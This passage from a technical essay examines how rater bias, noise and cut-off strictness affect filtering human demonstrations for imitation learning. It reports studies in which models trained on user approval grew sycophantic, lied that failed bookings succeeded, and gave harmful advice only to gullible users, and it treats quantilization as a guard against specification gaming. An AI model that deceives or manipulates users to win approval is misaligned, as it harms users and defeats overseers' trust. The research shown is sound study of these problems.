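With one rater, much of what passes is decided by chance, which doesn't systematically favor warm replies. With nine, chance matters less and the raters' real preferences matter more, including their mistaken preference for warmth. Adding raters therefore makes the selection less fair, but it is still worthwhile because it raises the average quality of the kept replies from about 0.8 points above the staff's average to 1.2.

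### How much of a rating belongs to the rater

Psychologists have studied these terms most closely in supervisors' ratings of employees. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analyzed samples of 392 and 342 employees in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. Rater-related effects accounted for more than 49% of the variation in ratings, and the employee's general level of performance for more than 27%. Specific dimensions, such as teamwork or communication, accounted for only 1% to 11%.

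A strong halo effect would explain the small share for dimensions, but people who are good at one part of a job may also be good at the rest. Either way, five separate grades from one rater contain much less than five separate pieces of information. The share for general level can include anything that raters respond to alike, not just performance, so it corresponds to $q_i + b_i$ in the model above.

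*Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects lasting differences in skill rather than luck or rater noise. Researchers often estimate it by correlating two raters' grades of the same people, which counts a shared bias as skill. A standard estimate for supervisors, from a meta-analysis of 40 studies, is 0.52. Jackson and colleagues also cite provisional estimates of around 0.8 for jobs where two raters watch the same person at the same time. Supervisors often see different parts of an employee's work, but everyone who grades a recorded demonstration can watch the same recording, so a developer can reasonably hope for reliability closer to 0.8.

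### Stars, thumbs and a racial gap

Some of the best field evidence on group bias comes from a study that Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It used data from a home-services platform where customers gave workers up to five stars and the ratings affected pay. According to Franklin, in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*, the data covered 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings in the United States and Canada. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars, compared with 4.79 for white workers, and earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

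The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without advance notice. The racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* specifies that this held for new workers, perhaps because established workers still had their old star ratings.

The platform's records don't show whether the two groups did equally good work. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which people rated identical work by white or non-white workers, and again found more bias with five stars. In *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, they suggest that a fine scale lets customers make small deductions they may not notice. Because most ratings are five stars, a four is a low rating even when the customer means it kindly. The number of options may matter less than what raters think they are being asked. Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change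 Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings* reports that the bias also shrank when participants kept the five stars but used them only to separate good work from the rest.

How much this bias distorts a developer's dataset depends on whether the filter selects jobs or workers. About 85% of the ratings were five stars, and white workers were between 3.5 and 3.9 percentage points more likely to get one. If 86% of white workers' jobs and 82% of non-white workers' jobs earned five stars, and non-white workers did 30% of all jobs, they would make up 29% of a dataset restricted to five-star jobs. Now suppose the developer instead keeps every job by workers who average at least 4.8 stars, and that workers' averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. This filter keeps 48% of white workers and 34% of non-white workers, so the non-white share falls to 24%. The effect is larger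 because averaging each worker's ratings removes the luck of individual customers but not the bias, as in the support example.

Switching to thumbs would not suit most developers, though. Under the new scale about 95% of ratings were positive, so a filter on thumbs-up would keep nearly everything, mediocre work included. The researchers suggest a better option for cases that need more detail, which is to ask several yes-or-no questions about well-defined criteria. Their study covered only male workers, and even a yes-or-no question can't correct raters who all mistake good work for bad. (Automatic filters for text quality can also favor some groups of writers, as a later section shows.)

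### How Waymo's raters grade driving

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a grading procedure that comes close to this advice. Their dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, contains 4,021 recordings of rare and difficult situations, each 20 seconds long. Software searched millions of miles of driving for candidates, and people then rejected about 70% of what it found. The grading of a recording has four steps:

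1. A rater watches the whole recording and chooses the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond. The rater also writes down the reason for the choice.
2. A machine-learning model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. Software groups them by features such as speed and lane changes, and passes on a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
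3. A rater picks three of these. At least one must be good driving, and the others should show different and possibly worse behavior.
4. A rater grades each of the three, starting from 10 points and making deductions for faults on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What counts as a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, a near miss or another danger | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
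| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Braking needlessly, suddenly or too cautiously | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, or overreacting to distant road users | 1 |

Fixed deductions leave less room for personal severity, and separate dimensions make the halo effect easier to spot. But the amounts are odd. A path whose only fault is hitting someone gets 8 points, the same as a path that brakes too cautiously and hesitates, and above the 6 points that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide, but they decide how much more, so their personal severity again affects the scores in the cases that matter most.

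Raters see the camera images, the map, labels for the other road users and the three paths drawn into the scene. They can also play the scene forward to compare each path with what the other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it gives them knowledge that no driver had. If a pedestrian on the curb never stepped out, raters can see braking for them as unnecessary and take off a point. If all the raters judge with hindsight, averaging their ratings won't remove the error.

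As with NAVSIM, raters cannot see how other road users would have responded to a different path. A drawn path also gives them little idea of how the ride would feel. But because a model generated the paths, raters cannot be biased by a driver's age, sex or accent.

### The rater feedback score and its floor

Raters grade three paths per scene, but a planner under test can produce any path. The *rater feedback score* therefore compares the planner's path with the graded ones three and five seconds after the critical moment. At each of these times, a rectangle surrounds the position on each graded path. For paths that start at 11 meters per second or more, the rectangle extends 4 meters ahead and behind and 1 meter to each side at three seconds, and 7.2 meters ahead and behind and 1.8 meters to each side at five seconds. It shrinks at lower starting speeds, to half that size below 1.4 meters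 per second.

Let $s$ be the grade of a path. Let $d$ be the planner's distance from it, lengthwise or sideways, as a multiple of the rectangle's limit in that direction, whichever multiple is larger. The planner earns

$$s \cdot 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}.$$

The planner gets the full grade inside the rectangle, and outside it the score falls tenfold for each additional multiple. The benchmark takes the best result over the three graded paths, averages the two time points and raises any score below 4 to 4. The table gives some results for a scene whose best path has a grade of 10. In the first three rows, the planner is too far from the other graded paths for them to affect the score.

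| Planner's path | Score |
|---|---|
| Inside the best path's rectangle | 10 |
| 25% beyond its limits at both times | 5.6 |
| 40% or more beyond its limits at both times | 4 |
| Close to a path with a grade of 2, far from the rest | 4 |
| Turns right where all three graded paths turn left | 4 |

The floor keeps a few disastrous scenes from dominating a planner's average, but it also hides how bad they were. A safe path that resembles none of the three gets the same 4 as a path that hits a cyclist. Weighting demonstrations by this score would give the path that hits the cyclist 40% of the weight of a perfect one. The rectangles are also large enough that a path can be 4 meters ahead of a perfect one at three seconds and still score 10. Those 4 meters may be the gap that the perfect path left in front of a pedestrian.

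Waymo released the score as a benchmark, on which Li and colleagues report 8.05 for a combination of two models. The developers of a planner called Poutine also used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning and reached 7.99. Neither group used it to filter human demonstrations, but a developer could give the same grading sheet to people reviewing recorded drives. The developer would first need to find out how far such raters agree, because Xu and colleagues report neither an agreement figure nor how many people grade each path.

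### When users do the rating

Companies can get free ratings from their users, who know things a hired rater doesn't, such as whether a support reply fixed the problem. But users can react badly to being contradicted, and they often like *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in a hypothetical scenario and in live conversations. The final version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, reports that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic AI when they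 could also choose a neutral or a challenging one. Yet people who had used the sycophantic version reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, and a rating given at the end of a chat comes too early to reflect an effect like that.

The preference is weaker in some of the data that developers train on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets in which people compared model replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user deserved agreement. Filtering on such preferences would promote some flattery along with much justified agreement.

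Training a model on user approval can do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

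In this case the feedback served as a reward rather than a filter on training examples, but user approval also helped to select the model. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. A trial that measures approval is unlikely to catch a fault that comes from training for approval. A developer who filters on thumbs-up ratings and then uses the same kind of rating to check the resulting policy has the same problem. The episode is weaker evidence of how strong the effect of filtering would be, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI has not separated their effects.

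### Training on the conversations users liked

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing a filter, because it used feedback to select training examples, although its method also learned from the bad ones. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. In each round, they selected the conversations with the best and worst user feedback, then trained the model to make replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely.

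Within a few rounds the model began telling users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error, and encouraging users who wanted to drink or steal. In an earlier variant, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only its best conversations, which is filtered behavior cloning of its own output. This led to similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

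The retention identity from the first section explains how a few rounds can be enough. Most of the runs kept only the top sixteenth of conversations, so a kind of reply that always passes the filter can become 16 times as common per round. Under perfect cloning, a lie that always passes and starts in 0.1% of conversations rises to 1.6%, then to 26%, and then fills all the kept data. A developer who filters a fixed log of human demonstrations once gets only the first of these increases.

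In a second experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognize them from their profiles and gave harmful advice only to them. This also follows from the identity, because filtering acts separately within each situation, and the user's profile is part of the situation. Even excellent feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't protect the 2%. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about which rater will grade it and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

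Adding another rater to veto harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at spotting.

The researchers simulated these users and wrote their weaknesses into the instructions, so the experiments can't show how many real users would reward such behavior. But they demonstrate that selecting examples by feedback can find and amplify a weakness if it exists, even without explicit reward maximization.

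### Which raters, how many and with what instructions

Users should judge whether a reply solved their problem, but someone else, with the relevant knowledge and no stake in the answer, should judge whether it was true. When both matter, the developer can keep the two ratings separate and require each demonstration to pass both.

Language models are cheaper than human raters, but some grade much more harshly than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 models grade essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their severity spanned 219 points. On another set of essays, the spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained humans differed by about 1%. With a fixed cut-off, replacing one model judge with another can change which demonstrations are kept, even if both rank them in the same order. Ranking each judge's demonstrations separately avoids this if the judges receive comparable demonstrations.

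The same precaution works for people. If work is assigned to raters at random, a developer can estimate each rater's severity from that rater's average and subtract it. Without random assignment, a rater who happened to get the worst drivers would look severe. The *many-facet Rasch model*, a standard statistical tool for harder cases, estimates rater severity and item difficulty together, as long as the raters' work overlaps. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that the usual versions assume a rater is equally severe toward everyone and unaffected by the order of the work. A rater who is harsh only toward one group, or only late in the day, violates these assumptions.

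How many raters to hire depends on how well they agree. If two raters' grades correlate at $\rho$, the average of $n$ such raters has reliability

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.52, as it was for the supervisors, averaging two raters gives a reliability of 0.68, four gives 0.81 and eight gives 0.90. If $\rho$ is 0.8, two raters already give 0.89. In simulated image labeling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reported steep gains from the first few raters and little more beyond six to eight. One way to use fewer ratings is to start with two raters per demonstration and add more only where their average is near the cut-off, since extra precision elsewhere rarely changes whether a demonstration is kept.

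Comparing two trained policies by human grades can take many more raters per item than the usual three to five. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how many ratings it takes to tell a model that matches the raters from a slightly corrupted copy. They resampled datasets with unusually many raters, including 350 conversations that 123 people had each graded for safety. On some measures, the conversations needed 40 to 100 raters each. Ignoring that the same person rates many items made the results look more certain than they were. On a set of social media comments, accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 by one measure. Developers should therefore record who gave each rating.

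The evidence favors instructions that ask raters a few yes-or-no questions, each about one defined fault. Hiding who made the demonstration removes the most direct cause of group bias. For driving, raters could commit to their grades before they see what the other road users did next, and then revise only the safety grade. Having each rater judge one dimension across many demonstrations, instead of all dimensions of one, may also reduce the halo effect.

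Agreement among raters is a poor guide to shared bias. In the example of warm and blunt replies, the raters' common dislike of bluntness slightly *raises* the correlation between them. *KαLOS finds Consensus* also reports that measured consensus rises when raters follow the same labeling convention. A developer can measure $b_i$ more directly by planting pairs of demonstrations that match in quality but differ in one suspect feature, such as the writer's name or the warmth of the tone. The gig-work researchers did this by showing people identical work by white and non-white workers. If the average grades within such pairs differ, the raters are biased on average, and hiring more raters of the same kind won't remove that bias.

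### Disagreement worth keeping

Many projects drop raters who often disagree with the rest. Some of these raters are careless, but others may know something that the majority doesn't. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two supervisors who rate the same employee differently and are both right, because one sees the employee with clients and the other sees them in logistics. The reliability of 0.52 is calculated as if every such difference were error, and the estimate rises considerably if even a moderate part of these differences is real information. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues more broadly that different kinds of raters, such as bosses and colleagues, can have different but equally valid views of the same person.

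Screening raters can change what a policy learns. Suppose ten people grade a drive in which the car passes close to a cyclist. Seven give it 9 points, and three who cycle to work give it 5. The average is 7.8, so a cut-off of 8 rejects the drive. If the developer has already dismissed the three for disagreeing too often, the average is 9, the drive is kept, and the policy learns to pass cyclists closely, even though the agreement statistics have improved.

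In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000), each manager had seven raters, including two bosses, two peers and two subordinates. This design can help to separate the effect of a rater's position from individual quirks. If the two subordinates agree with each other but not with the bosses, the difference probably comes from their position, whereas a rater who agrees with nobody is probably showing a quirk of their own. A developer of a driving system could likewise have two cyclists and two non-cyclists grade the same drives.

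It is safer to dismiss raters for contradicting themselves when they see the same demonstration twice, or for missing obvious planted faults, than for differing from the majority. The remaining careful raters will still disagree. The developer can average their ratings, which usually lets the larger group prevail, or keep only drives that both cyclists and non-cyclists accept, which gives each group a veto and may remove a lot of ordinary driving. The developer has to choose based on whose objections the policy ought to respect, which no statistic can determine.

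## Deciding how many demonstrations to discard

Once a developer has ratings, they must choose how strict a cut-off to use. A stricter cut-off raises the average rating of the demonstrations that are kept, but it leaves fewer demonstrations, from fewer people and covering fewer situations.

Discarding more demonstrations eliminates rare situations first. Suppose a company has 5,000 recorded drives, and in 10 of them an ambulance comes up behind the car. If a filter keeps the top 10% of all drives and these 10 pass at the average rate, there is a 35% chance that it removes all of them, leaving the policy with no example of what to do. If drivers lose points for the time they spend pulled over, so that only 4% of these drives pass, the chance rises to about two thirds.

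### Quality against quantity

*Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared four cut-offs on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body that earns reward for walking. The data came from a reinforcement-learning agent rather than people, and covered the agent's whole training history, roughly 2,000 trajectories of very uneven quality. Policies cloned from the top 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of trajectories by return were all mediocre. The clone of the full dataset averaged a return of about 2,100, compared with 2,685 for the data itself and 4,866 for the fully trained agent.

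Liu and colleagues blame the loose filters' results on bad examples and the strict filters' results on too few examples. A policy trained on few examples makes small errors that lead it into situations the examples don't cover, where it makes bigger errors. They reached 4,391 by cloning in stages. At each stage they trained the policy on the trajectories closest to its current behavior, and discarded those with returns below a rising minimum. This works because a policy that already resembles its demonstrator needs fewer examples to match it. A simpler schedule, which started with all the trajectories and repeatedly dropped the worst 20%, was less reliable. The staged method depends on having a series of demonstrators, each slightly better than the last, which an agent's training history provides but a group of human drivers may not.

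The best cut-off depends on how much data there is. The 2021 paper that introduced the Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned policy, compared cloning different top percentages of the data. Cloning the top 10% beat cloning everything on average in simulated robot tasks, but did worse on Atari games, where the researchers used only a small sample of the available data.

A bound from Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, shows both sides of the trade-off. If no trajectory can earn a return above 1, the clone's expected shortfall from the best possible policy is at most about

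$$\frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|\,H}{N},$$

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the effective length of the task, $|S|$ the number of possible situations and $N$ the number of recorded situation-action pairs. $C$ measures how badly the data matches the best policy. It is the largest ratio between how often that policy would meet a situation and take an action there, and how often the pair appears in the data. If the best policy produced the data, $C$ is 1.

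More data of the same kind shrinks only the second term. Keeping a tenth of the data multiplies that term by ten, so by this bound the filter helps only if the first term falls by more than nine times the second term's original value. That is easy with millions of examples but may be impossible with a few hundred. A filter can also increase the first term. If it removes every drive with an ambulance, $C$ becomes infinite, however good the remaining drives are. The bound describes a worst case, so a developer can use it to understand the trade-off but not to choose the cut-off.

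The number of good examples left can matter more than the percentage. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, found that 100,000 expert samples were typically enough to train a successful policy in their simulated tasks, but were hard to find when poor samples outnumbered them almost 65 to one. They filtered single actions instead of whole trajectories, keeping those that a learned model estimated to be better than what the policy would do. The filter rejected more than half of the data in a typical task and up to 90% in some, which left few usable examples in each training batch. Many estimates were also so close to the cut-off that noise determined whether the action was kept. Sampling the promising actions more often solved the shortage in each batch and reduced the problem of noise.

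Newer work also supports grading demonstrations over applying a single cutoff. Finer grading raises quality without discarding more data, and it helped in Qin and Springenberg's robot tasks even after they had cut the data to the top 10%.

### How much of a high rating is skill

Suppose a demonstration's rating is $y = q + e$, where $q$ is the demonstrator's lasting skill and $e$ is everything else, including easy traffic and a generous rater. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, define the role of luck as the share of the variation in success that remains among people of equal skill. Reliability, $r$, is the rest:

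$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

If skill and luck are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate of the skill behind a rating is $r$ times the rating, with both measured from the average. With a reliability of $r = 0.25$, the top 10% of demonstrations have ratings that average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, but only a quarter of that lead is due to skill. If the same people repeated the task with fresh luck, their ratings would average only 0.44 standard deviations above the mean, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

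| Share kept | Left from 5,000 | Average rating | Average skill if reliability is 0.25 | Average skill if reliability is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.798 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 1.271 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 500 | 1.755 | 0.44 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 50 | 2.665 | 0.67 | 2.13 |

At the lower reliability, moving from the top half to the top tenth buys 0.24 standard deviations of skill and costs 2,000 demonstrations.

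A reliability of 0.25 may be reasonable for a demonstration, which is a single attempt, even though supervisors judging months of work agree more closely. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* reports agreement of 0.43 between supervisors on contextual performance, which covers contributions outside a person's core tasks, such as helping colleagues. Agreement was 0.56 when the ratings were only for research and 0.36 when they served administrative purposes. Raters can also agree closely when the outcome reveals little about skill, because two raters who watch a lucky attempt will both say it went well.

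Collecting more attempts per person helps in a way that adding raters cannot. The formula for averaging raters in the previous section also applies to attempts, and averaging four attempts raises reliability from 0.25 to 0.57. Keeping the top 10% of people by their four-attempt average then selects for as much skill as keeping the top 1% on one attempt, while retaining ten times the share of people.

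### When the best results are mostly luck

If skill and luck both follow bell curves, a higher rating always indicates more skill on average, even if only slightly more. This can fail when luck has a long tail, so that extreme luck is rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1 plus a luck term that never changed. Each period, they replaced the worst-performing 10% with new firms. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a long-tailed distribution, the share rose at first and then fell back toward the 50% it started from. Firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

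Bayes' rule shows why. If half of the firms are skilled, the odds that a firm with performance $x$ is skilled are $f(x-1)/f(x)$, where $f$ is the density of luck. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this equals $e^{x-1/2}$, which grows without limit. For the long-tailed distribution in the simulation it is

$$\frac{1+x^2}{1+(x-1)^2}.$$

The chance that a firm is skilled peaks at 72% when its performance is about 1.6, then falls to 55% at 10 and barely above 50% at 100. A performance of 100 takes enormous luck, and one point of skill hardly changes the odds of reaching it.

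The decline disappeared when Denrell and colleagues redrew every firm's luck each period. So a developer can remove luck by recording new attempts, but not by rescoring the same recordings.

An earlier model by Denrell and Liu (2012) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that performance in the model depends on merit and on how strongly early success leads to further success. People differ more in this second factor than in merit, so the very top performers tend to be those whose early luck grew the most, and the second-best group has the highest expected merit. Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts on the main US singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their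 next single.

Chart positions measure popularity, so this is indirect evidence about talent. The mechanism matters most for ratings that other people can see. If early upvotes on a forum answer attract more upvotes, a developer who trains a language model on only the most upvoted answers may do worse than one who also includes answers with somewhat fewer upvotes.

### Risk-takers above a high cut-off

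A strict filter can backfire if some people take more risks than others, even when outcomes don't have long tails. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed. Half of the demonstrators are careful, and their outcomes average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half take risks, and their outcomes average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A policy that clones the kept data chooses each approach as often as it appears there, but its outcomes follow that approach's original, unfiltered distribution.

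| Keep outcomes above | Share kept | Risk-takers among them | Clone's average outcome | Clone's outcomes below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100% | 50% | 0.10 | 3.4% |
| −0.8 | 75% | 44% | 0.11 | 3.0% |
| 0 | 54% | 46% | 0.11 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 26% | 59% | 0.08 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 82% | 0.04 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 96% | 0.01 | 6.4% |

A cut-off of about −0.8 gives the best average outcome and discards only the worst quarter of the data. Risk-takers are concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so a low cut-off disproportionately removes them, while a high one leaves almost nobody else. At a cut-off of 3, the clone has a lower average outcome than the unfiltered demonstrators and nearly twice as many disasters.

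This is consistent with the guarantee in the first section that perfect cloning of successes never lowers the success rate. The filter selected for the chance of a spectacular result, and if success means an outcome above 3, that chance rose from 3.5% to 6.4%. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) proves a related result about a search method that repeatedly keeps a top percentage of candidate solutions and samples new ones like them. When the scores are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the outcomes, not their average. The paper's remedy is a proportional version of the rule.

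Weighting each demonstration in proportion to its outcome only slightly favors the careful group in the example. If the developer adds 10 to every outcome so that almost none are negative, risk-takers make up 49.5% of the weighted data.

Demonstrators may also change their behavior once they know about the cut-off. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk at all. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of participants played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Risk-taking fell when the researchers stopped showing participants the winners' decisions or reduced the number of contestants. A company that pays a bonus only for the top few percent of demonstrations, and circulates those as examples, creates the conditions that encouraged risk-taking in the experiment.

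Inviting more candidates can hurt for the same reason. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020), a theoretical paper on contests, finds that a firm can sometimes expect a better chief executive from an internal competition than from an open one, even though an outsider might be the best. This can happen when outsiders are less likely than insiders to be capable, because the larger field encourages risk-taking.

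### How people copy winners

People also filter by outcome when they choose whom to imitate. In *Imitation and Luck*, Offerman and Schotter (2007) asked participants to make a risky decision whose result depended partly on luck. Before deciding, participants could look at others who had faced the same problem, ranked by success. They mostly looked up lucky risk-seekers and copied them, rather than using the information to work out a good answer.

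The second experiment used a takeover game. In the standard version, a company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely. It is worth 50% more to a bidder, who doesn't know the value. The owner accepts any bid at or above the company's value to them. A successful bid of $60 buys a company worth, on average, $30 to the owner and $45 to the bidder, for an average loss of $15. The best bid is zero, but a bidder who offers $60 and happens to get a company worth $60 to its owner makes $30 and rises to the top of the ranking.

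Participants again copied successful people, which pushed them toward bolder bids in both versions of the task. This made results worse in the version where people tend to bid too much and better in the one where they tend to bid too little. The published version by Offerman and Schotter (2009) adds that imitating the best was not the optimal strategy in any of the tasks.

Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019), in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, isolated the effect of luck. Their 96 participants chose six times between a certain $1.10 and a coin flip for $2 or nothing, so gambling earned 10 cents less on average each time. Beforehand, each participant saw the choices and winnings of one supposed earlier player. Two of the three possible players had gambled five times out of six, but one had won $11.10 and the other $1.10. Participants who saw the lucky player gambled 2.56 times on average,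 and those who saw the unlucky one 1.33 times. A filter on winnings would make the same mistake by keeping the lucky player and dropping the unlucky one, though they had made identical choices.

Advice from the best performers has a similar problem. *Tips From the Top*, which reports studies with 8,693 participants in total, found that their advice helped no more than advice from others. Recipients thought it had helped more, apparently because the best performers wrote more of it. A developer who collects written explanations should therefore not assume that the best performers' explanations are the best to copy.

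Economic theory offers a better rule for copying. Offerman and Schotter cite *Which one should I imitate?* (1999) by Karl Schlag, an economist who studies which imitation rules lead people to better actions when results are noisy. Under his best-known rule, *proportional imitation*, a person compares their result with one other person's, never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference between their results.

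To see why it works, suppose approach A yields a random payoff $a$ and approach B a random payoff $b$. When users of the two approaches meet, the net movement toward B is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(b-a,0)]-\mathbb{E}[\max(a-b,0)] = \mathbb{E}[b]-\mathbb{E}[a].$$

Only the average payoffs matter under this rule, because a large lucky win attracts more people but an equally large loss drives as many away. Copying the single best result in a crowd lacks this balance because it ignores the losses. The rule requires payoffs within known limits, so that the probabilities stay below 1, and it improves behavior slowly.

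### Quantilization and the case for mild filtering

So far we have assumed that the rating is noisy but correct on average. If it also omits something important, research on AI safety provides a separate argument for a mild cut-off. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization* as an alternative to maximizing a score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer instead takes a trusted distribution of actions, ranks them by the score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. When the trusted distribution consists of human demonstrations, this amounts to imitating the top $q$ of them, as *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes.

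The guarantee takes one step to derive. Let $D(a)$ be the share of demonstrations that take action $a$. By the retention identity from the first section, a filter that keeps a fraction $q$ of the data can raise that share to at most $D(a)/q$. Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost of zero or more that the rating ignores, and that the cost averages $k$ over all demonstrators. Since no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as common,

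$$\text{average hidden cost after filtering} \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}.$$

If one demonstrated trip in 10,000 involves some harm that the ratings don't measure, a policy that perfectly clones the top-rated 10% of trips causes that harm on at most one trip in 1,000. Cloning only the top 1% raises this limit to one in 100. A system that maximizes the rating has no such limit, because it may choose the harmful action every time.

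Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and hidden harm averages 0.1 per demonstration. The guaranteed result, which is the average rating of the kept demonstrations minus the largest average hidden harm they could carry, is 0.60 for the top half, 0.90 for the top fifth, 0.06 for the top 5% and −7.3 for the top 1%. If hidden harm averages only 0.01, the best choice is the top 2% or 3%. Developers rarely know this average, $k$. These are also worst cases, in which the highest-rated demonstrations carry all the harm, but the possible harm grows much faster than the average rating as the filter gets stricter.

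The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The demonstrators behave acceptably on average. If they don't, $k$ is already large.
- The rating may overlook harm but not much good. Suppose 90% of demonstrations have an unrated benefit of 1 point and 10% have an unrated cost of 9, so that the two cancel. A filter that keeps exactly the costly 10% moves the hidden average from 0 to −9. Carey shows that if unrated benefits have no upper limit, quantilization guarantees nothing, and plain imitation offers the best guarantee.
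- The developer filters only once, since the limit multiplies with each round.
- The filter acts on whole trajectories. Taking the top half of the options at each of ten successive decisions could make a sequence 1,024 times as common.

Carey tested the idea on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed rating. In Hopper, where a one-legged body should hop forward, the rating was how far the body leaned. In a pinball game, it was the score, which players could inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In a task where a car had to climb out of a valley, the rating was how far right the car was.

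In all three tasks, reinforcement learning earned a high rating but did badly at the real task, and the filtered clones did better. Compared with cloning everyone, keeping the top 1% helped substantially in Hopper, but milder filters barely helped, and in the other two tasks the filtered clones did somewhat worse. Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Scarce data may partly explain the weaker results, since the top 1% would be about 38 trajectories for Hopper, 9 for the car and 4 for pinball. The experiments support filtering over maximizing a flawed rating, but they give little reason to prefer it to plain imitation.

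### A procedure for setting the cut-off

1. **Measure reliability across attempts.** Have a sample of people do comparable tasks at least twice, and correlate each person's first rating with their second. Have two raters grade some of the same recordings as well. If raters agree but a person's attempts don't, the noise is in the events, and hiring more raters won't help.
2. **Rate people over many attempts.** In the example of careful and risk-taking demonstrators, the top 10% of single outcomes come mostly from risk-takers (82%). If the developer ranks people by their average over 25 attempts, risk-takers make up about 58% of the top tenth, and over 100 attempts about 31%. Record each person's spread too. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, argue that rewarding raw outcomes encourages gambling, and suggest adjusting for risk as one alternative.
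3. **Keep the chosen people's ordinary attempts.** Taking only their best ones brings back the selection for luck that the averaging removed. Luck within a single trajectory needs other methods, which the next section covers.
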